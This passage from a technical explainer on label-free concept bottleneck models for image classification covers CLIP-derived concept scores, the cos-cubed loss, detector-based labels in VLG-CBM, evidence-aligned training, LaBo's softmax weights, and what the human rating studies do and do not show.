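The best function, softWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It gives a word a high score if CLIP rates the word as a likely description of those images but an unlikely one for the top images of other neurons. Because softWPMI depends on the ranking of the images, a small change in the layer's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Oikarinen and colleagues use cos cubed, despite its lower accuracy, because it changes smoothly with the weights.

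When the tool chose from 20,000 common English words instead, the chosen words had an average similarity of 0.45 to the true class names with either cos cubed or softWPMI, compared with 0.26 with plain cosine.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the plain cosine does badly because it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron strongly. Cubing addresses this, but their plain cosine also lacks standardisation. Raw CLIP scores for a phrase are all of similar size, so part of the improvement from 10% to 63% probably comes from subtracting the mean, though the table doesn't show how much.

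The test also uses neurons that already represent a class, so it shows that cos cubed can identify the concept a neuron represents, but not that training a neuron to maximise cos cubed will make it represent the intended concept. Oikarinen and Weng's tool, using softWPMI, correctly named 22 of 59 bird species from CIFAR-100 images alone, which include no birds. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is a reason for caution, because a neuron can match CLIP's scores for a concept on images that never show it.

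Later designs still use this loss. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a concept layer with it on small batches of images, and gives the same reason for the third power.

### Training and computing cost

Oikarinen and colleagues start with random weights in W_c and train them with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They stop when the similarity on held-out validation images starts to fall, because further training would fit peculiarities of the training images.

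Finally, they delete every concept whose neuron has a similarity below 0.45 on the validation images, a cutoff they chose by hand. In the example, they would delete neuron B's concept, since its similarity is 0.39. The cutoff removes concepts that the backbone can't reproduce but not ones that CLIP scored wrongly, because a neuron that perfectly copies a column of wrong CLIP scores has a similarity of 1.

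The whole process takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card, depending on the dataset. Most of that time is spent running the backbone and CLIP over the training images. Designers can save these outputs and reuse them for other models on the same dataset. The remaining training then takes less than four hours, even on ImageNet. For ImageNet, W_c has 4,505 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 9.2 million weights, and the backbone's weights don't change.

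### Scores for parts of an image

A column of P has one score per image, so the layer learns nothing about where a concept appears. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, extend the method to a seven-by-seven grid of positions in each image. They draw a red circle around each position and pass the marked image to CLIP, whose score then mostly reflects the circled area. The loss sums the cos-cubed similarities over all concepts and positions.

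The layer needs no more weights than before, because it applies the same row of W_c at each position. It outputs a map for each concept, so a user can correct a score in one area only. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, then classified it correctly after a user raised the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the area of the lights. The drawback is that CLIP has to process each training image 49 times to prepare the scores, which comes to about 63 million passes for ImageNet.

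### Whether the neurons fit their names

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the concept names in a study they added to the paper after its conference version. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the ten validation images that activated a neuron most and rated from 1 to 5 whether the neuron's concept described them. Three raters judged each of the 4,505 neurons in the ImageNet model.

For comparison, other tasks showed the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 backbone. These neurons have no built-in names, so their names came from CLIP-Dissect.

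| | Concept neurons | Ordinary neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| "Agree" or "strongly agree" | 76.4% | 65.2% |
| "Disagree" or "strongly disagree" | 13.5% | 20.1% |

With thousands of neurons from each model, chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Four of the paper's authors also rated 100 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They were stricter than the paid raters but found a larger gap, with averages of 3.66 and 3.30.

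The concept neurons had passed the 0.45 cutoff, while the ordinary neurons had not been filtered, but this probably made little difference to the comparison. When Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the construction with a newly generated concept list, the cutoff removed only 82 of 4,462 concepts. Even if a similar share of failing neurons had been included and all received the lowest rating, the concept neurons' average would have fallen by only about 0.05.

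The choice of images favoured the ordinary neurons. CLIP-Dissect named them using the same validation images that the raters saw, while the concept neurons had fixed names and were trained on different images.

An ordinary neuron can also get a low rating because it has a poor name, even if it responds to something clear. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), CLIP-Dissect tended to produce abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The ratings therefore support the claim that concept neurons fit their names better than ordinary neurons fit the names CLIP-Dissect gives them, but not a broader claim about the neurons alone.

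A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the images with the strongest activations. This tests whether the concept is present when the neuron is highly active, but not whether the neuron is active when the concept is present. For example, a neuron named "a red head" would get the highest rating even if it responded to the red heads of woodpeckers but not to those of other birds.

Oikarinen and Weng, who co-wrote the label-free CBM paper, later made this criticism of their own study and many similar ones in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). The paper treats such ratings as roughly measuring recall, which here means the share of a neuron's strongest images that contain the named concept. In its example, a neuron responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "animal" and the correct name, "pet", have a perfect recall of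 1, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal that is a pet.

They also tested 18 measures by adding enough false labels to double the number of images labeled as showing the concept. A reliable measure should then give the neuron's name a lower score. Recall did not fall for any neuron, while the correlation between activations and the concept's presence fell for more than 99% of them.

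Another follow-up, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated the correlation across all validation images for 100 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Neurons in this type of layer had averaged 3.65 out of 5 in the rating study, but with names from CLIP-Dissect, the average correlation was only 0.15 or 0.18, depending on how the raters' answers were combined. Rater errors lower these figures, since workers were wrong about 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as "lizard", but an automated judge used instead of the workers gave only 0.19.

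CLIP-Dissect still ranked second among the five naming methods in this comparison, so it was not an unusually weak baseline for the rating study. The best method was the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations.

The follow-up did not include concept neurons, which may well do better because training ties them to a concept across all training images. But the cos-cubed loss gives most weight to images with extreme scores, and the rating study covered only the most highly activating images, so both provide little evidence that the neurons match their concepts on the images in between. A proper test is now affordable, since the follow-up's method costs $0.72 per neuron, or about $3,200 for all 4,505 concept neurons.

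Benou and Riklin Raviv ran a smaller rating study of their own model, with 25 users and 20 neurons from each of two models. Their model's concept neurons also received better ratings than ResNet-50 neurons named by CLIP-Dissect. The users saw each neuron's five most activating images, so the study has the same limitation.

### Whether the explanations seem reasonable

In a separate Mechanical Turk study, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people to compare two models' explanations of the same prediction. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, without numbers. In every comparison, one model was the label-free CBM with its sparse final layer. The other was an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer, or a label-free CBM with a dense final layer. The researchers again used CLIP-Dissect to name the neurons of the two ResNet-50s. Each of the three comparisons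 used 350 images and three raters per image, for 3,150 judgments in total.

Raters found the label-free CBM's explanation more reasonable in 64.2% of the comparisons with the ordinary network and in 65.2% of those with its sparse version. Many answers were inconsistent; for example, some raters called both explanations equally reasonable but also gave a reason for preferring one. After Oikarinen and colleagues removed everyone who had given an inconsistent answer, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. They decided to do this after seeing how noisy the responses were, so the lower figures are safer to cite, though the preference is clear in both sets.

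Oikarinen and colleagues were surprised that sparsity made almost no difference to the ratings. They attribute this to sparse and non-sparse models often having similar top concepts. In a sparse model, the five largest contributions often account for 60% to 70% of the decision, compared with a few percent in a non-sparse one. The explanations showed raters only the concepts' names, so a list of five can look equally convincing whether it covers most of a decision or hardly any of it.

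The study also can't reliably show whether neurons measure the concepts they are named after. GPT-3 generated the concept list by describing the classes, so concepts with large weights for "goldfish" are likely to sound right for a goldfish even if their neurons measure something else. Raters most often said they preferred an explanation because it was more relevant to the image, which they could judge from the picture and the words alone. Oikarinen and colleagues also used only images that all four models had classified correctly, so the results don't show whether the explanations help people notice when a model is wrong, which is one of the main reasons to want them.

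### Subjects on which CLIP is a poor teacher

Oikarinen and colleagues write that their method works best where CLIP works well, and may do worse on small datasets that require specialist knowledge, such as medical ones. If such a dataset has concept labels, they recommend using them in an original concept bottleneck model or a post-hoc CBM. They also advise working with a human expert where a language model may miss important concepts. The hospital with the lesion classifier could build a label-free CBM, but it would have little reason to trust its concept scores.

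One solution is to replace CLIP with another teacher. Oikarinen and Weng had already suggested this for CLIP-Dissect, which they expected to struggle with astronomical images. Any model with a similar pair of encoders can take CLIP's place. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the idea to a dataset on collapsed lungs that has no concept labels. It takes its scores from CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, and splits each concept's scores into two groups to obtain yes-or-no labels. Replacing the teacher only works in fields where someone has already trained such a model on enough images and text.

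CLIP can also be unreliable on ordinary photographs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on birds and monuments, images without a concept scored higher on average than images of the same class with it in 40% to 50% of cases. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that how much such scores differ from expert labels varies with the task.

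Some researchers have stopped using CLIP as the teacher. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026) align an existing classifier's class probabilities with probabilities derived from the text of the class names. Their method needs no labelled images, and they applied it to more than 40 classifiers.

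## Errors in the concept training signal, and object detectors as an alternative to CLIP

A concept layer can learn the right concept from partly wrong labels if the mistakes have no pattern. Suppose CLIP wrongly labels a random tenth of the training images as containing a boat. Those images have no common feature that the layer could learn in place of boats. If CLIP instead labels every image with water as containing a boat, the layer learns to detect water, and its output is still named "boat".

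*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept layer as faithful if its scores are as close as possible to the true concepts on the task's images. The paper studies two causes of unfaithful layers. The images used to learn the concepts may come from a different dataset than the task's images, as when a post-hoc CBM learns "stripes" from Broden and applies it to CIFAR-10. The concept labels may also contain systematic errors.

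### Concept vectors from another image collection

Covariate shift means that a concept has the same meaning in two collections but the images look different. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound from the theory of learning across domains. The concept error on the task's images is at most the sum of four terms:

- the error on the example images;
- half the divergence between the two collections, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell their embeddings apart;
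- an allowance for the limited number of images;
- the combined error of the best single rule for both collections, which should be negligible if the concept means the same in both.

The divergence can be estimated without concept labels for the task's images, by training a classifier to predict from an embedding which collection the image came from. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess gives a divergence of 0. One that errs on 10% of images gives 1.6, and the bound then allows an extra concept error of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out very little. The estimate is therefore better for comparing possible sources of example images than for guaranteeing that one of them is good.

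Across four collections of synthetic images, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that concept vectors lost when moved from one collection to another. For transfers between Broden and CUB, after matching concepts such as "beak" and "bill", the correlation was above 0.85, though a test with two collections is weaker evidence.

### A test with known concepts

The synthetic images come from the Elements dataset, in which every object, such as a red striped square, has a shape, a colour and a texture. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a backbone on pictures with several objects, then built bottleneck models that identify the object in pictures with only one. There are 36 classes, so guessing gives about 3% accuracy.

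Schmalwasser and colleagues could replace the learned final layer with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, which is known because the true concepts are known. If the scores measure the named concepts, this fixed rule should work about as well as the learned layer.

| Model | Source of the training signal | Concepts correct | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
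|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Post-hoc CBM | Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Post-hoc CBM | Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Post-hoc CBM | Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Label-free CBM | True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
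| Label-free CBM | DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is another image model that can be paired with text. VLG-CBM uses the object detector Grounding DINO in place of CLIP.

The learned final layer hides every failure because it fits its weights to whatever the scores contain. The vectors from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other patterns of the same kind, so checking them on the example images would not have revealed the problem either.

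The share of concepts classified correctly can also be misleading. The vectors learned from pictures where all objects share the concept classified only 70% of concepts correctly, yet the fixed rule reached 99% with them. These vectors had a cosine of 0.97 with the directions learned from true labels, so probably only the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was wrong.

### Why systematic errors do more harm

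The difference between random and systematic errors follows from how a linear layer learns. With squared error or cross-entropy as the loss, training ends when the average of (prediction − label) × embedding is zero for every concept and every number in the embedding. Suppose the labels c̃ come from a model such as CLIP and the true labels are c. The trained layer is also optimal for the true labels if, for every concept j and every embedding number i, the average over all images of

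(c̃_j(x) − c_j(x)) × f_i(x)

is zero. This holds if the labels are correct, but also if the label errors are unrelated to the embedding.

For example, suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for the 50 images with water and −1 for the 50 without. A labelling model wrongly adds "boat" to ten images. If five of them show water, the average is (5 − 5)/100 = 0, and the errors do not affect the layer's weight for water in the "boat" score. If all ten show water, the average is 10/100 = 0.1, and training increases that weight.

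The label-free CBM with 25% random errors fits this account. It agreed with only 75% of its noisy training labels but got 98% of the true concepts right. Random errors make the scores less extreme, because some images with a concept are labeled "absent", but they affect all such images alike and so don't change the ranking.

CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO made systematic errors. On Elements and on the first 50 concepts of CUB, these errors had statistically significant correlations with the backbone's activations, while randomly flipped labels did not. The CUB result matters more for practice because it uses real photographs and human labels.

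Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the average correlation to choose among labelling models. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so by this measure Grounding DINO, with the lowest value, is the best choice. But the values are close together, and accuracy under the fixed rule ranks the models in the opposite order, at 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The correlation does not measure how large the errors are. Its derivation also does not cover the cos-cubed loss of label-free CBM, so the correlation is only a guide for that design.

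The 4% for Grounding DINO is weak evidence of how it would perform on photographs. The detector learned from natural images and mostly failed to find the concepts in geometric shapes on a white background, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. A layer that marks nearly every concept as absent can still be right about most concepts in this dataset, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture.

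Debole and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing labels from vision-language models with expert annotations. The poorer labels lowered concept accuracy and, on some datasets, let more unintended information into the scores. They suggest accounting for the labelling model's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts it handles worst.

### Training on detected objects

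Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace CLIP's graded scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes an image and a list of phrases and draws boxes around whatever matches them. They had found that label-free CBMs often predict concepts that don't match the image, and that some concepts, such as "loud music", can't be seen at all. Their method has six steps:

1. Ask a language model for visual features of each class, as in label-free CBM.
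2. Give Grounding DINO each training image together with the candidate concepts of that image's class. Each box it returns has a concept and a confidence.
3. Discard boxes whose confidence is not above 0.15.
4. Remove every concept that has no box left in the whole training set.
5. Label each image 1 for the concepts that have a box and 0 for all others.
6. Train the concept bottleneck layer on these yes/no labels with binary cross-entropy, then freeze it and fit a sparse final layer.

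The boxes also provide extra training data. The method crops some images to a randomly chosen box and labels them with only the concept in that box, so that the layer trains on, for example, an orange beak without the rest of the bird. On CUB, cropping with a probability of 0.2 raised class accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and cropping every time lowered it by more than three.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's concept labels. It found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of the concepts it reported were correct. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the share of present concepts it found from 99% to 87%, while the share of its reports that were correct stayed at about 71%. The detector's confidence therefore barely helps separate correct reports from false ones.

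Srivastava and colleagues consider the effect of these false reports minimal, citing the model's accuracy and the images that activate each neuron most. But a learned final layer can make the model accurate even when its concepts are wrong, and looking only at the most activating images has the same limitation as in the label-free CBM rating study.

The VLG-CBM paper also repeated the comparison of explanations from the label-free CBM study, using 200 images with three raters for each. On a scale where 3 is a tie, VLG-CBM scored 3.33 and label-free CBM 2.67. One likely reason is that VLG-CBM rarely explains a class by the absence of a concept. On CUB, negated concepts such as "not a red crest" made up 0.56% of its top five contributions, compared with 23.1% for label-free CBM.

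### Class information in the labels

The detector receives only the candidate concepts of the image's own class, so the labels depend on the class as well as the picture. Suppose the language model lists "red head" for the red-headed woodpecker but not for the cardinal. Every photograph of a cardinal then gets a 0 for "red head", even if its head is visibly red. If no other species has "red head" on its list, only photographs of red-headed woodpeckers can get a 1, and the layer can fit its training labels for this concept by learning to recognise that species.

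De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested VLG-CBM with random words as concepts. It still reached the accuracy of a black-box model, with an average of only about 1.5 contributing concepts. Presumably the detector often draws a box even for an unsuitable word, so the label becomes a marker for the class.

When De Santis and colleagues checked each concept on all images instead, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts. Accuracy was then lower with fewer concepts, as expected of a real bottleneck. The drawback is that this takes much more annotation than checking each image only for its own class's concepts.

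The species-level CUB labels of Koh and colleagues also contain class information, but "red head" applies to every species that has one, so the label alone can't identify the species. VLG-CBM's lists don't ensure that classes share concepts in this way, so its high accuracy with five concepts per class is weak evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after. This weakness probably didn't affect the Elements test, where Schmalwasser and colleagues describe giving the detector the whole concept list for every image.

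### Deriving the concept scores from class names

Sammani and colleagues combine a frozen classifier, such as one trained on ImageNet, with a frozen text encoder trained only on text. Their design doesn't need CLIP or Grounding DINO, which both learned from large collections of images with text. A small network g maps the classifier's embedding f(x) into the text encoder's space. To train g, they compare g(f(x)) with the text embedding of "an image of a" followed by each class name, convert the similarities to probabilities, and adjust g until these match the original classifier's probabilities.

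After training, the score of a concept is the cosine between g(f(x)) and the concept's text embedding. The final layer needs no training, because the weight of a concept for a class is the cosine between their two text embeddings. With the concepts' text embeddings as the rows of a matrix C and those of the class prompts as the rows of U, the class scores are

z(x) = U CᵀC g(f(x))

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 converted in this way reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The best of the 40 converted classifiers reached 86.4%, a loss of about one point. Sammani and colleagues report higher accuracy than CLIP-based bottleneck models, but they used different backbones, which were trained on ImageNet's labels.

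The formula also shows why this accuracy is a poor measure of the concepts. If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the concepts would have no effect, and the formula would reduce to U g(f(x)), the class scores without a bottleneck. A concept list preserves accuracy by spreading evenly over the text space, whether or not its words describe the images. This may be why a list of 20,000 common English words reached 79.3% on one backbone, against 76.4% for concepts that a language model wrote for the classes.

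Another concern is that g learns only from class names. It places a picture of a goldfish near the text "goldfish", which the text encoder associates with "fins", so "fins" gets a high score even if the fins aren't visible. Sammani and colleagues found cases where such associations are wrong. For example, the top concepts for the duck called a drake included "Rihanna" and "lyric", which relate to the musician Drake. They note that the wrong associations make up only about 0.01% of the prediction score, but with 20,000 concepts, the average concept contributes just 0.005%.

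They interpret a high score for "lift arm on the side" on pictures of dumbbells as a sign that the classifier relies on the arms that often appear with dumbbells in the training images. That may be right, but a text encoder could also produce the score from the word "dumbbell" alone.

In a test with ten ImageNet classes, setting the scores of five concepts related to the correct class to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This confirms that the model uses the concepts, but not that the scores depend on whether the concepts are visible.

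### Training on the location of the evidence

Even when the yes/no labels are correct, a concept neuron may respond to the wrong part of the image. If every bird with a red head in the training data also has white wing patches, a neuron named "red head" can respond to the wings. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* presents EA-CBM, an evidence-aligned model that also learns from outlines of the region where each concept appears.

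EA-CBM divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 positions and scores each concept at every position. The average over all positions is the concept score that goes to the final layer, so one can see exactly how much each part of the image contributed. Three training terms use the outlines:

- The features inside an outlined region should match the vector of the region's own concept better than those of other concepts.
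- A concept's evidence should be positive inside its region and negative outside.
- Blurring the region should lower the concept score more than blurring another part of the object.

The outlines are needed only for training. To measure localisation, the paper finds the point of strongest evidence for a concept and counts a hit if a window around it touches the concept's region. The window covers about 16% of the image, so near misses often count as hits. The table compares three models on the same CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone. "Presence" is the mean average precision of the concept scores, and "location" is the percentage of hits.

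| Dataset | Label-free CBM, presence | VLG-CBM, presence | EA-CBM, presence | Label-free CBM, location | VLG-CBM, location | EA-CBM, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 10.7 | 37.0 | 88.4 | 55.5 | 30.3 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 41.5 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 21.3 | 39.9 | 80.8 | 63.8 | 44.7 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 22.9 | 89.0 | 99.3 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 99.4 |
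| CUB | 18.2 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 22.4 | 98.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 40.0 | 27.4 | 73.2 | 91.3 | 17.5 | 99.9 |

VLG-CBM predicts the presence of concepts better than label-free CBM on five of the six datasets, often by a wide margin, so detected objects seem to be a better training signal than CLIP's scores. But it locates concepts worse on all six, even though its labels come from boxes. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts every concept that a model has removed from its list as a miss. VLG-CBM also discards the position of each box, except in the crops, and keeps only whether the concept is present.

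EA-CBM leads in location partly because it trains on the kind of region that the test uses. Removing the three region terms lowered its share of hits by 35 to 81 points but barely changed class accuracy or the presence scores. A model can therefore predict concepts about as well from the wrong part of an image as from the right part. It can also locate the right part but predict concepts poorly, as on CUB, where EA-CBM locates the right region 98.4% of the time but has a presence score of only 32.1.

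Unlike label-free models, EA-CBM needs human annotations of both concept labels and regions. With annotations for only 5% of the training images (200 photographs on CUB), it still located concepts better than all twelve competing models on all six datasets.

EA-CBM also retrains the last block of CLIP's image encoder. When that block was frozen, the model located concepts almost as well, but its accuracy on CUB fell from 85.9% to 75.5%, below the 84.4% of a linear probe.

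## Using CLIP's scores directly, with weights that start from the language model

LaBo has no concept layer to train, because it uses CLIP's dot products as its concept scores. With t_j for the text embedding of phrase j, the score is

s_j(x) = f(x) · t_j

so each row of W_c is a text embedding. Post-hoc CBM computes the same scores when its concept vectors are CLIP text embeddings of length one. What Yang and colleagues changed is mainly the final layer.

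The backbone therefore has to be CLIP or a similar model. In return, training takes little compute. With saved image embeddings, one pass through ImageNet's training set takes less than a minute on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

### CompDL, a forerunner with human-written attributes

Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, had already trained a linear classifier on CLIP's concept scores. Yang and colleagues call this method CompDL, although its final name was CompMap. For CUB, the method turns each of the dataset's human-written bird attributes into a sentence such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". CLIP scores every image against every sentence, and logistic regression learns to predict the species from the scores.

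With all the training data, CompDL reached 52.6% accuracy on CUB. Yang and colleagues report 71.8% for LaBo and 75.5% for a linear probe, all with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. LaBo's CUB models used 2,000 concepts written for the 200 species, while CompDL used a human-written list of at most 312, so the gap between them doesn't show that LaBo's weights are better. The CompDL figure also comes from the earlier paper, which describes a different split of the images.

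Yun and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CLIP recognises the attributes at all. When they gave the true attributes to the classifier trained on CLIP's scores, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 8.0%. A classifier trained on the true attributes reached 98.0%, partly because all birds of a species share the same attribute labels. The classifier trained on CLIP's scores had clearly not learned which attributes belong to which species. Only 37.6% of its largest weights were on attributes that the species has, compared with 96.5% for the classifier trained on the true attributes.

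Replacing closely spaced similarities with zeros and ones may explain part of the fall to 8.0%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same replacement raised accuracy on a simpler dataset, where each class combines one object with one attribute, as in "ripe apple". On CUB, the scores contain enough information to identify many species, but a classifier that learns its weights freely can use this information without giving large weights to the right concepts.

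### Softmax weights and their starting values

LaBo learns one number a_kj for each class k and concept j, and a softmax turns these numbers into the weights w_kj of the final layer. In the version that the paper's text describes, the softmax runs over concepts:

w_kj = exp(a_kj) / (exp(a_k1) + exp(a_k2) + … + exp(a_kM))

The weights of each class are then positive and sum to 1. The class score is their weighted average of the concept scores, with no added constant:

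z_k(x) = w_k1 s_1(x) + w_k2 s_2(x) + … + w_kM s_M(x)

LaBo's score for a class equals the dot product of the image embedding f(x) with a weighted average of the text embeddings of the concept descriptions. Training adjusts the weights. CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead compares the image with one sentence per class.

Before training, Yang and colleagues set a_kj to 1 if concept j is among those selected for class k from GPT-3's sentences, and to 0 otherwise. On ImageNet they use 50 concepts for each of 1,000 classes, which makes 50,000 concepts and 50 million weights. With one labelled image per class, the model must learn all these weights from only 1,000 images. A good starting point therefore helps most when there are few images, as Yang and colleagues' comparison with random starting weights confirms.

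The starting values already define a sensible classifier. Suppose every class has n selected concepts. Its score before training is

z_k(x) = [sum of all M scores + (e − 1) × sum of the class's own n scores] / [M + (e − 1) n]

where e is about 2.718. The sum of all scores and the denominator are the same for every class, so the model predicts the class whose own concepts have the highest average CLIP score.

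### A worked example

A small example has two classes, woodpecker and goldfinch, and three concepts. The language model generated "red head" for the woodpecker, "yellow belly" for the goldfinch and "pointed beak" for both. CLIP gives an image a score of 0.26 for "red head", 0.22 for "yellow belly" and 0.18 for "pointed beak".

| | Red head | Pointed beak | Yellow belly | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
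| CLIP's concept score | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | – |
| Woodpecker, starting value | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Woodpecker, weight | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | – |
| Woodpecker, contribution | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.028 | 0.231 |
| Goldfinch, starting value | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Goldfinch, weight | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | – |
| Goldfinch, contribution | 0.040 | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.209 |

Each row of starting values contains two ones and a zero. The softmax exponentiates these to e, e and 1, then divides each by their sum, 6.44, which gives two weights of 0.422 and one of 0.155. The model predicts "woodpecker", which scores 0.231 against 0.209 for the other class. "Pointed beak" adds the same amount to both scores, so the prediction depends on the other two concepts.

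If training raises the woodpecker's value for "red head" from 1 to 2, the woodpecker's weights become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The increase in the weight for "red head" lowers the weights for the woodpecker's other two concepts but doesn't change the goldfinch's weights.

### A disagreement between the text and the formula

In the paper's text, the softmax runs along the concepts axis, but the denominator in its formula sums over classes. Under the formula, each concept's weights sum to 1 across the classes. In the example, "red head" then starts with a weight of 0.731 for the woodpecker and 0.269 for the goldfinch, "pointed beak" with 0.5 for each, and "yellow belly" with 0.269 and 0.731. The class scores are 0.348 for the woodpecker and 0.312 for the goldfinch, so the prediction is still the woodpecker.

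In the formula's version, each concept's weights sum to 1 across classes. If training raises the woodpecker's value for "red head" to 2, the goldfinch's weight for "red head" falls from 0.269 to 0.119, and the woodpecker's other weights don't change. In the text's version, each class's weights sum to 1 across concepts, so the same change would lower the woodpecker's other weights instead. Readers comparing LaBo's weights need to know which version was used, because a weight of 0.7 is most of a concept's total weight in the formula's version but most of a class's total weight in the text's version.

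The paper alone doesn't show which version produced the published results. Readers can check asso_opt.py, which defines the model in the released code, *LaBo*.

### What positive weights rule out

In either version, every weight is above zero, so a concept can't count against a class. Label-free CBM can give "yellow belly" a negative weight for the woodpecker, so a bird without a yellow belly gains points for "NOT yellow belly". In LaBo, a missing yellow belly only makes the concept's positive contribution smaller, and the woodpecker in the example still gains 0.028 from it.

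Even when all weights are positive, a concept can favour one class over another. A higher score for "yellow belly" raises the class scores of both the woodpecker and the goldfinch, but it raises the goldfinch's more. Adding the same number to every class's weight for one concept changes all class scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same. For example, adding 2 to weights of −1 for the woodpecker and 1 for the goldfinch makes them 1 and 3. Positive weights therefore restrict the explanations more than the predictions.

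With the formula's version of the softmax, one can rewrite any set of weights this way by shifting each concept's weights so that they are all positive and every concept has the same total, then dividing everything by that total. The text's version also requires every class to have the same total, which is a real restriction when there are few concepts.

Because no weight is zero, the number of effective concepts per class is the size of the whole concept set, which is 50,000 on ImageNet. With the softmax as the text gives it, a class's own 50 concepts start with only about 0.27% of its total weight. The model can still tell the classes apart because the other concepts start with the same weight in nearly every class, so their contributions largely cancel. But a full list of contributions would be far too long to read, and a short list would leave out most of the score.

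### Why the softmax improves accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared the softmax with other ways of turning the learned numbers into weights. The table gives mean accuracy over their eleven datasets.

| Function | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.0% | 71.9% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| None | 52.7% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 81.3% |
| Sigmoid | 52.2% | 62.6% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
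| ReLU | 50.4% | 56.6% | 61.8% | 68.0% |

The sigmoid squeezes each number separately into the range from 0 to 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The lower accuracy of "none" is surprising because that model can have any weights, including every set that the softmax can produce. The difference must therefore come from how training chooses the weights. The softmax makes every weight positive and fixes their total. The sigmoid only makes them positive, and it does no better than "none", so positive weights alone don't explain the softmax's advantage.

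A fixed total probably keeps the model closer to its starting point. Yang and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which changes each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, and they set that rate to 0.00001 for ImageNet. Suppose the concept scores are all about 0.2 and a step raises all 50,000 numbers of one class. Without a softmax, that class's score rises by 0.00001 × 50,000 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the correct class's 50 concepts score 0.02 higher on average than another class's, it starts with a lead of 50 × 0.02 = 1, which ten such steps for the other class would cancel. With a softmax over concepts, raising all of a class's numbers equally doesn't change its weights.

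The 1-shot results fit this explanation. Without the softmax, LaBo averages 52.7%, close to the 51.7% of a linear probe, so most of the benefit of the language model's suggestions is lost. The explanation is less certain for the full data, where staying near the starting point should matter less. Part of the gap there could also come from learning rates that suited the softmax better than the alternatives.

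With ReLU, training never changes most of the numbers, because they start at exactly 0, where PyTorch, which LaBo uses, treats ReLU's slope as 0. If Yang and colleagues kept the usual starting values in this comparison, each class could use only the concepts initially selected for it, and would permanently lose any whose number fell to 0 or below. This would explain why ReLU gains the least from more training images.

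### How well the weights and scores fit the concept names

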